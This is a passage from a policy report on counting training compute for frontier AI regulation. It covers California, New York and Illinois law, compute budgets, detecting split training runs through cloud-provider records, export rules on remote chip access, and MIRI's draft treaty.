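President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. Its reporting requirements applied to models trained with that much compute, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* names the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 as examples of rules covering later training, but does not name the order. The order did commission a study of the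 risks from other people fine-tuning openly released models, according to its text in the Federal Register (2023).

The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model. California dropped that approach in its next attempt, SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

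California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This total includes computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments followed in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *The RAISE Act*, 2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced New York's definition of a frontier model with California's. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same count, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law does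 so. The Illinois details below come from an earlier version, the engrossed bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since September 2025 | In effect from January 2027 | Enacted, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 |
| Later training counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
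| Affiliates' revenue counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A group "acting in concert" can be one developer | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Large developers disclose their owners | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people can use in the three states. It describes only a handful of models as above 10^26 FLOP now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Congress was also considering several bills in August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an American AI policy group. A federal law could override the state laws.

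### Which pieces the state laws add together

The example model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is too small for any of these laws. One company might train a model with ten times as much compute, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, in two stages of just under 10^26 each. The state laws add the two stages together. Their definitions contain no time limit or condition on where the chips are, so pausing between stages or using a second data centre doesn't change the total.

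The duties can also begin before the total passes the threshold. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass it. A company that plans both stages is therefore covered when it starts the first.

The American laws are less clear about other ways of dividing the work. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the rollouts, but the laws don't mention generating synthetic data for pretraining, which the EU's rules count if the data is private. The American laws don't mention merging either. One could treat four separately trained branches as modifications of the same base model and add up their compute, but a developer could argue that each branch is its own model.

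The largest gap appears when two unrelated companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one uses 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights, and the other adds the same amount. The finished model totals 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and seems to be a frontier model, because the definition includes compute from the original run. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to pass the threshold. Neither company did, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company would be the provider of a new model, because it added more than a third of the original compute.

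A court might avoid this result by crediting the second company with the first one's training. The Illinois bill makes that easier because its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and doesn't require that person to have supplied all of that power.

### What the $500 million tier does

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another.

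A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. Only those with enough revenue to count as large must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and regularly report on risks from using their own models internally. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties also apply only to large developers, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

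Revenue is easy to check, but it measures sales rather than AI development. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $100 million. A start-up could pay for several such runs with investors' money and still have no revenue. Its investors' revenue would count only if they controlled the company. A company whose sales rise sharply in January also stays in the lower tier until the following year.

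New York's original text covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in aggregate on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This test was more closely tied to training than California's revenue test is. The amendments adopted the revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

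The laws combine affiliates only when counting revenue. Suppose two subsidiaries of one group each train a branch with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the group then merges the branches. Under SB 53, the group's billions in revenue matter only if an entity in the group first qualifies as a frontier developer by compute. The parent company might qualify if it "initiated" the training of both branches. New York and Illinois could also treat the subsidiaries as one person acting in concert.

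### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

Much of what SB 53 requires of large developers already applies to the company rather than to each model, including protecting unreleased weights, assigning responsibility for safety and controlling the internal use of models. Doing these things separately for each model would make little sense. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, add that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning and often behave alike, so testing both can be redundant. They therefore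 suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models.

Regulating the company would also avoid most disputes about divided training. If a developer has to protect all its models and report on all its training, a regulator doesn't need to decide whether two stages belong to the same run. The state laws avoid only some of these disputes, because they don't cover a company until it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Deciding whether it has done so still requires a correct compute total for at least one model.

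A law without that first condition would need to select companies another way, such as by revenue, development spending or compute. Whichever measure it used, it would have to deal with small companies and with companies that work together.

### Small firms, shell companies, joint ventures and contractors

A small company can have a capable model, particularly if it builds on someone else's. SB 53 acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and leaves that problem to later legislation. New York's original text addressed part of it by covering models distilled from frontier models if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

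Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate implies a price of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, so $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A student like the one in the earlier distillation example, which took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP including the compute used to generate its teacher's text, would have cost about half the $5 million limit. A rule based on company size does even less about such a model, so it can't fully replace examining individual models.

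Shell companies are a smaller problem for a revenue test than for a compute limit. Splitting a business into several companies doesn't lower its total revenue if the law adds affiliates' revenue together, but it would multiply a compute allowance that applied to each company separately. The affiliate definition covers ownership through intermediaries. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to name their owners, down to a 5% stake for privately held companies. Companies below the revenue threshold don't have to disclose their owners, however, even though a regulator might most want to know who is behind a new firm.

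Control is also too narrow a test for some partnerships, because two companies can plan a training effort together without either owning the other. New York and Illinois cover these cases with the phrase "acting in concert", but a regulator has to prove that the companies coordinated, which requires evidence of their plans, as it does with cash and tax. Casper and colleagues similarly define a developer to include several legal entities "in formal partnership", which works best when a regulator can find a contract.

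In a joint venture, the law also has to decide whose total the compute belongs to. Suppose two companies each use 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP on their own models and 0.8 × 10^25 on a joint one, under a limit of 10^25 per developer:

| How the law assigns the joint run | Total for each company | Total for the venture | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the joint venture alone | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 | No |
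| Half to each company | 0.9 × 10^25 | Not counted separately | No |
| In full to each company | 1.3 × 10^25 | Not counted separately | Yes |

Each partner can keep a complete copy of the weights, so each gets a model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a good reason to assign the full amount to each partner instead of splitting it in half, which would seem fair if compute were money. Counting it twice does no harm as long as nobody adds the companies' totals together.

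Training work done by a contractor should count toward the customer's total, since the customer decides what to train and receives the result. If a cloud company had to count everything its customers trained, it would exceed any limit immediately. The state laws broadly assign the work to the customer too. A customer that orders a training run has "initiated" it, while companies that only host or license other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out for New York. For Composer 2, Cursor's total would therefore include the rollouts that Fireworks AI generated.

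### A compute budget and its size

A compute budget would add up the computation a developer and its affiliates use over a period, such as a year, and compare the total with a limit. A developer that exceeded the limit could become subject to safety duties, or a stricter version could forbid exceeding it. New York's original test was similar but used a developer-wide total in dollars. A budget in FLOP needs a time window because any company that keeps training, however slowly, would eventually exceed the limit if the total never reset.

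The main difficulty is the amount of computing that a large developer does. An H100 at 40% utilisation supplies in one year:

10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

A company with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 H100s for a year, or 8,000 for five weeks.

| Compute | Chip-years | Time on 100,000 H100s |
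|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 3 days |
| Example model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 6 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 1 year |

If the yearly budget were 10^25 FLOP and covered all computation, this company would use it up by 3 January. It would probably not have trained any model by then, because the computation used to serve customers would also count toward the budget.

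### Counting inference or leaving it out

Serving a model with 200 billion active parameters takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An annual budget of 10^25 FLOP would allow 25 trillion tokens, or about 70 billion a day, which a million users would exhaust at 70,000 tokens each. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for widely used models. A budget therefore has to exempt inference or be far larger than any training run it is meant to limit.

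Kumar and Manning give figures that help to estimate how much larger. For 2025 and 2026, they assume that 40% of AI compute goes into training released models and 60% into everything else, including inference and experiments. They also assume that the largest run of a year takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute in the years they use to test their model. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 took 46%. If the same shares applied inside one company whose largest run used R, its total would be:

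at a share of 50%: R ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = 5R

at a share of 5%: R ÷ (0.4 × 0.05) = 50R

A budget that did not restrict normal business would therefore need to be 5 to 50 times the largest run. The lower end is more realistic, because Kumar and Manning's shares describe the whole industry, where training is divided among many companies. For the example model, even the lower end is 10^26 FLOP. The developer could then stop its other work and spend the whole budget on one model with five times the example's compute. Such a budget limits the size of a company's operations but does little to limit the size of a single model.

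Exempting inference allows a much lower budget but makes inspection harder, because someone has to distinguish serving customers from generating rollouts, which look the same on the chip. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, a developer that counted every rollout as exempt inference would record 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.35 × 10^25. The regulator would also have to decide whether experiments count toward the budget. Safety research and failed ideas would use it up if they did, but exempting experiments would give the developer a reason to describe early training as one.

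SB 53 offers useful criteria for judging these choices. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition applies to them, how complex the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A budget for all computation does well on all three, because the developer knows how many chips it has and an outsider can estimate the total by multiplying chips by time. A budget for training alone is better targeted but much harder to verify.

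Using two limits at once would reduce the trade-off. A per-model threshold could identify large models, and a generous developer-wide budget could serve as a cross-check by flagging companies whose total compute looks too large for the models they have declared. A company flagged by mistake would only face questions.

### How the window affects waiting

Suppose a training-only budget allows 10^25 FLOP a year, and a developer with 10,000 H100s wants to train the example model in two stages of just under 10^25 FLOP each. Together, the stages take 58 days. How long the developer must wait depends on the design of the window.

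If a compute limit applies to each calendar year, a developer can end the first stage of training in December and begin the second in January without waiting. A rolling window removes this advantage by adding up the compute used over the previous 12 months, every day. The second stage can then begin only when the first stage's compute starts to leave the window, a year after it was used.

Carry-over lets a developer save unused allowance for later. This is useful because chips arrive late and runs fail, and because developers would otherwise have an incentive to use up whatever was left each December. But a developer can also gain by waiting. If it trains nothing for one year, it can use twice the normal amount in the next, with the newest algorithms.

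As before, the last column below values year-old compute at a third of the same amount today, which is pessimistic about the older stage.

| Budget | Time to finish the example model | What its compute is worth at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 per calendar year | 58 days, across the New Year | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 in any 12 months | 13 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 per calendar year, one unused year carried over | 14 months, or 58 days after an idle year | 2 × 10^25 |
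| 2 × 10^25 in any 24 months | 58 days, at any time | 2 × 10^25 |

A budget that combines carry-over with calendar years is particularly weak. After an idle year, the developer could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP in November and December and another 10^25 in January, which is three times the yearly allowance within about three months. The last row has the same average allowance as the others, but it permits the whole run at once, followed by nearly two years without training. Lengthening the window therefore helps only if the allowance doesn't grow with it.

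A rolling year without carry-over discourages waiting the most, because a developer that waits loses about a third of the value of its compute and releases its model a year late. It is also the harshest on a developer whose run fails. A small carry-over, such as 10% of the yearly amount, would help such a developer somewhat without making room for a second stage.

A limit on computing speed would prevent a developer from saving any unused compute for later. If a developer could operate chips with a combined peak of 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the equivalent of 800 H100s, it could perform about 10^25 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. The example model would take two years, much longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the best length for a run. In 8.6 months, the developer could use only about 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

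Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips, but the compute a developer got from those chips would depend on how well it used them. The same chips supply 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^25 at 60%, the range that Erben and colleagues give. A speed limit on all chips would also restrict inference, and more severely than a yearly budget would, because a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. The limit would have to apply to all of a developer's sites and affiliates together, since otherwise a second site would double the permitted speed.

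### Separate triggers for cost and compute

Compute budgets and per-model thresholds both need rules about which work to include. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for such rules, written without a particular law in mind. They start by saying that a developer should count all the compute used to develop the final system, even if the final model did not need it. This includes abandoned branches, calculations repeated to save memory, and the training of teacher models. Their example of a narrow count is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, which helped to teach it.

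They would allow two exemptions. Developers could leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can show that it doesn't make the model more capable. Developers could also leave out resources that were already openly available, because anyone can use these for free and records of them are often poor. Regulators might still count a resource that the same developer released within the previous six months or so.

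The remaining principles cover administration. Developers could use reasonable estimates, but would have to explain them in an itemised report that an auditor could check. Regulators would update the thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, and a model that crossed either one would fall under the rules.

The last principle is needed because developers can trade money for compute. They can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot. Each measure is also useful where the other is unknown or misleading. A developer that buys answers from a closed model may not know how much compute they took, but it knows what it paid. A discount on chips, meanwhile, lowers the cost of a run without changing its compute.

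New York's original definition instead required a model to pass both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, so a model below either threshold was exempt. If computing per dollar grows at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $100 million today will cost about $74 million next year, and the cost condition would exempt it. When passing either threshold is enough to cover a model, falling prices gradually weaken the cost threshold but leave the compute threshold in place.

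The table applies separate triggers to variations of the example model. It assumes thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and $10 million, and a price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP unless stated otherwise.

| What the developer does | Compute counted | Cost counted | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains both halves itself | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | Both |
| Trains the second half after a formal partner trained the first | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | Both |
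| Trains the second half from a stranger's open checkpoint | Just under 10^25 | Just under $10 million | Neither |
| Trains with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and buys $5 million of text from a closed model | 0.8 × 10^25, plus an estimate for the text | $13 million | Cost |
| Trains with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at half the usual price | 1.2 × 10^25 | $6 million | Compute |

The second trigger is useful in the last two rows. In the fourth, the developer's estimate for the purchased text might be too low, but the invoice puts the model above the cost threshold anyway. In the fifth, New York's original approach, adapted to these figures, would not have covered the model because it was cheap.

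The third row is the serious weakness. A free checkpoint adds neither compute nor cost to the developer's total, so both triggers leave out the same half of the training. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem and solve it for partners with a formal agreement, but not for strangers. Counting a model together with its ancestors would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP in all of the first three rows. They argue that open models already give everyone the same starting point. That is reasonable if a law is meant to measure what a developer contributed, but less convincing if it is meant to find capable models, because the finished model is as capable as if one company had done all the work. They leave open how to treat further training of an open model that was already above the threshold.

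Counting all computation can push a training run over the 10^25 FLOP threshold without making the model any better. Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory, for example, adds a third to the count, so a run of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula becomes 1.07 × 10^25. The European Commission excludes this repeated work, but Casper and colleagues would count it because exclusions give developers room to argue. Including it also helps an inspector who can see only the hardware's total.

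Cost is also harder to define than it appears in the two-trigger rule. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour and hardware purchases from what they call development, yet their main example of why a cost trigger is necessary is expensive human-written data. A company might buy expert answers from a supplier or pay its own staff to write them, and it is unclear whether the staff's pay would count. A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, so the rule would need a standard price per chip-hour. That developer's cost figure would then largely be its compute multiplied by the standard price.

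## Detecting divided training from cloud providers' records

A developer that rents chips from cloud companies leaves records with them. A regulator could use these records to total the developer's compute without relying on the developer's own figures. Several proposals would therefore have cloud companies identify their large customers and report those customers' training to the government.

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers, doubted that cloud providers' records would reveal divided training. In "Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds", published in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in autumn 2024, he pointed out that checking every cloud customer would be a huge burden, so the proposals limited checks to large jobs. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required them only when a customer used enough compute to train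 a model covered by the bill. Ball objected that customers who know the published threshold can keep each piece of a run below it. A run split into three or four pieces, or even millions, might then leave no single data centre with anything to report.

Ball was unsure whether this would ever be practical. In 2024 he thought nobody yet knew whether one run could span data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chips. He expected progress because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it, including universities with small clusters and Chinese developers short of chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained across data centres with different owners, and Google DeepMind has mixed different kinds of chips in its experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, both at modest scale.

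His objection is strongest against a rule applied to each data centre separately. Seferis and Fist instead propose adding up a customer's jobs across all cloud companies in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). Fist also co-wrote the earlier *Governing Through the Cloud*, which supplies much of the evidence about what these companies record.

### What the method assumes

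Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- These companies record each job's chips, duration, network speed and incoming and outgoing data, without looking at the customer's code or training data.
- They know who each customer is.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central authority, using codes instead of customers' names.
- The developer wants a finished model within about 18 months.

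The assumption about records is the best supported, since cloud companies already collect most of these figures to reserve chips and monitor their equipment. Sharing the figures is mainly a political problem, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

The figure of ten companies is more doubtful. Few companies can host a whole run of 10^26 FLOP, but many more can host a piece of one. Covenant-72B's participants needed only eight chips each. An authority would need reports from far more than ten companies to find every piece.

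The last assumption defines success. Seferis and Fist accept that their method can't stop a determined developer from ever training a large model. They consider it "effectively safe" if training one undetected would take at least three years, because other developers will have moved ahead by then.

### Two checks on a customer's jobs

The method begins by classifying each job. If the customer declares a job as training, the cloud company classifies it as training. Otherwise, the company compares the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines with set limits. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because a divided run consists of smaller jobs. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest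 a limit of 10^24.

One argument is that disguising a job can only add activity to it, so the figures for a real training run can't fall below the limits. This is convincing for total operations, but speed and bandwidth also depend on how the customer arranges the work.

The next step adds up the compute used by the jobs that the classification picked out for one customer. It totals jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, first separately and then together. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any combined speed reaches a speed limit, the customer is due for inspection. Like a bank's suspicious activity report, this result only starts an inquiry.

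Suppose the legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains the example model in two stages, each spread over two data centres. The records show four jobs of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each job is large enough to count as potential training, and they total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the method detects the divided run.

The published procedure has a gap because its input covers only jobs that are running or waiting to run. If the developer submits the second stage after the first has finished, the first is no longer on the list, so the total is just under 10^25. Cloud companies could fix this by keeping records of finished jobs for several years.

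### Turning three years into a number of chips

The speed limit doesn't depend on old records. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stays below it needs three to four years to reach the legal threshold. For 10^26 FLOP and three years, it is:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At 40% utilisation, this takes about 2,700 H100s. It takes about 1,200 of Nvidia's newer B200s, based on the chip speeds in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But the procedure measures "theoretical" operations, which suggests using the chips' peak speed. At that speed, about 1,070 H100s would reach the limit.

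Dividing a run into consecutive stages doesn't lower its speed, so this check can detect the first stage while it is still running. It also works for simultaneous jobs, whose speeds add up, if the method can link them.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Seferis and Fist also cite, the three-year delay shrinks to about two years. A developer that waits 13 months then needs only about 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP to match what 10^26 achieves today, which takes another 11 months at the permitted speed. Seferis and Fist recommend revising the limits regularly to keep up with better algorithms. Lower limits would preserve the delay but affect more customers.

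### How many ordinary customers would be flagged

Seferis and Fist don't estimate the number of false alarms. They assume the burden is acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but the speed limit applies to anyone who uses enough chips for any purpose.

The table gives an upper bound, assuming 40% utilisation. If cloud companies rent out a million H100s in total, at most 370 customers can each use 2,700 of them at once. The costs assume the earlier price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP.

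| Legal threshold | H100s at the speed limit | Yearly cost of using them | Most customers per million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,700 | $33 million | 370 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 270 | $3.3 million | 3,700 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 27 | $330,000 | 37,000 |

The real numbers would be lower, because a few customers rent most of the chips. Still, the method is much easier to defend at 10^26 FLOP than at the lower thresholds, because an authority could question a few hundred customers a year. At 10^24, it would be investigating companies and universities that rent four servers.

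Many of these customers would be serving models instead of training them. For a 10^25 threshold, the speed limit allows a third of the yearly budget of 10^25 FLOP discussed earlier, so a chatbot with about 330,000 heavy users could trigger an inspection.

The speed limit would also flag developers who train lawfully. On 10,000 H100s, the example model trains at about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, nearly four times the speed limit for a 10^26 threshold, but its total is a fifth of that threshold. Because exceeding either limit is enough, a single hour at that speed would flag the developer. An authority could exempt short jobs by applying the speed limit only after a customer has used 10^24 FLOP. A customer training right at the speed limit would take 11 days to reach that total.

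The harm from false alarms depends on how the inspection works, which Seferis and Fist don't describe in detail. A company that serves chatbot users could show its customer traffic, and a developer could give its model's size and number of training tokens. But if the authority stopped jobs until it had finished checking, even a few hundred false alarms would be expensive.

Nobody has measured how well the method works. Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and report no experiment or field trial. Some cloud companies have published records of past jobs, but Seferis and Fist say these don't represent frontier training, so they couldn't be used to calculate a realistic error rate. The argument that the method is feasible therefore depends on whether cloud companies can reliably classify jobs, including those that customers try to disguise.

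### When the pieces barely communicate

Seferis and Fist say their method fails when the pieces run simultaneously and need almost no communication, as when experts train separately before being merged. They consider DiLoCo less of a problem because, even if it cuts traffic a thousandfold, training a frontier model would still require sending a lot of data at regular intervals. They also note that the experiments they cite used at most about a billion parameters and 32 chips.

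Distributed training experiments have since become much larger. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that advances in these methods could let developers train at frontier scale without large data centres.

The amount of traffic that counts as a connection therefore matters a great deal. To set that threshold, Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lower the result by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. For the example model, the figure before that reduction is 400,000 terabytes, the amount that data-parallel training would send. The other rows use the same model and assume that each method works at this size.

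| How the sites share the work | Data each site sends over the run |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 400,000 terabytes |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 100 steps | 4,000 terabytes |
| Covenant-72B's compression, exchanging every 30 steps | 180 terabytes |
| Separate branches, merged once | 0.4 terabytes |

Lowering the starting point by a factor of 1,000 gives 400 terabytes, which would connect only the sites in the first two rows. A limit low enough to connect those in the third would also connect many unrelated jobs. The example model's training text alone is roughly 70 terabytes, at about four bytes per token, so copying it between data centres could look like joint training. To detect merged branches, the limit would have to be so low that downloading one large open model would exceed it.

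Regular traffic is less suspicious than it used to be. Seferis and Fist reason that an ordinary training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, but developers now routinely exchange such data in reinforcement learning with remote rollouts, as for Composer 2. Streaming DiLoCo also makes the regular traffic pattern less distinct.

An authority could avoid the problem by adding up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would cover merged branches and remote rollouts if one company rented all the chips. It would also add unrelated projects together, with the same drawbacks as a developer-wide compute budget. Those drawbacks may be acceptable at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since crossing it would only lead to a question to the customer.

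Even this change would miss pieces that belong to different customers, because the procedure examines one customer at a time. It would not have connected Covenant-72B's participants to one another, or Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 to Cursor's later work. An authority could also compare traffic between customers, but it would need to know where the data went, and the assumed records cover only how much data enters and leaves. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through online storage, so storage companies would have to supply records too.

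The method also doesn't cover developers that train in their own data centres, as several of the largest do. For those runs, an authority would again depend on the developers' own figures.

### Whether cloud companies must identify their customers

The United States has proposed but not adopted a general rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, though Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies "are already required" to do so. Companies collect names and payment details, but these don't necessarily show who owns or controls a customer.

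In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. They would have had to identify the real owner of every account, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). They would also have had to report foreign customers whose jobs could produce a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty would not have covered training by American customers, so the government could not have used it to add up a domestic developer's jobs.

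The internet infrastructure group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers gave too little guidance on what a compliant programme would require, and that its definition of an American provider did not reflect "market realities on customer information access". Ball thought the rule would almost certainly become policy, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists it as a proposal. The rule's legal basis was partly Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

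A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American export rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export such chips if the seller knows that a foreign data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

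The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined peak speed. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed it. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. This limit, like the speed limit Seferis and Fist propose, doesn't change if a customer pauses between stages.

The rule also adds together linked data centres that share resources and workloads, even if their only links are digital. It covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But it counts chips by data centre, so it doesn't combine what one customer rents from unconnected providers.

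Chip sellers must do much of the checking. They must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the seller is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it can resolve the doubt. This gives foreign data centres a strong reason to identify their customers, because they may otherwise be unable to buy chips.

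The rule still gives an authority looking for divided training only a small part of the information it needs. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, and its limit covers only customers from the listed countries. It also doesn't require anyone to report how many FLOP a customer used.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the authority to regulate it. The rule is in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change it.

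The EU's AI Act makes the company that provides a model, not the cloud company that hosts the training, responsible for reporting its compute. Malaysia is considering disclosure rules for data centres. Its trade minister said in November that they would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help estimate a data centre's computing capacity, but they wouldn't show which customers used its chips.

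## MIRI's draft treaty and its limit on unregistered chip clusters

Cloud companies' records cover only the chips they rent out, but the draft treaty from MIRI, an American research organisation, would have governments register all but the smallest groups of AI chips, whoever owns them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would keep the registers and monitor training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist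 yet.

### What the draft bans

The draft's rules depend on how much compute a training run uses:

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

To get approval, a developer must show the technical body its code and data, and estimate the run's compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then both agree in writing. The technical body can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

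Covenant-72B was small enough to be allowed, but its developers would have needed approval.

The limit on post-training is lower because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those weights, but they can ban large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By the earlier estimates, Cursor's work on Composer 2 would come to at least 90 times this limit.

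The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A run spread across several sites is still one run. The draft is less clear about consecutive stages, because nothing in it explicitly adds one run to the next. Two rounds of post-training with 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP each might count separately, although together they exceed the limit. The second round would need approval because it is above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could refuse it. Smaller rounds need no approval, so their total might go unnoticed. A rule that added the training compute of a model's ancestors to its own would remove the ambiguity.

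### How a limit on chips supports a limit on training

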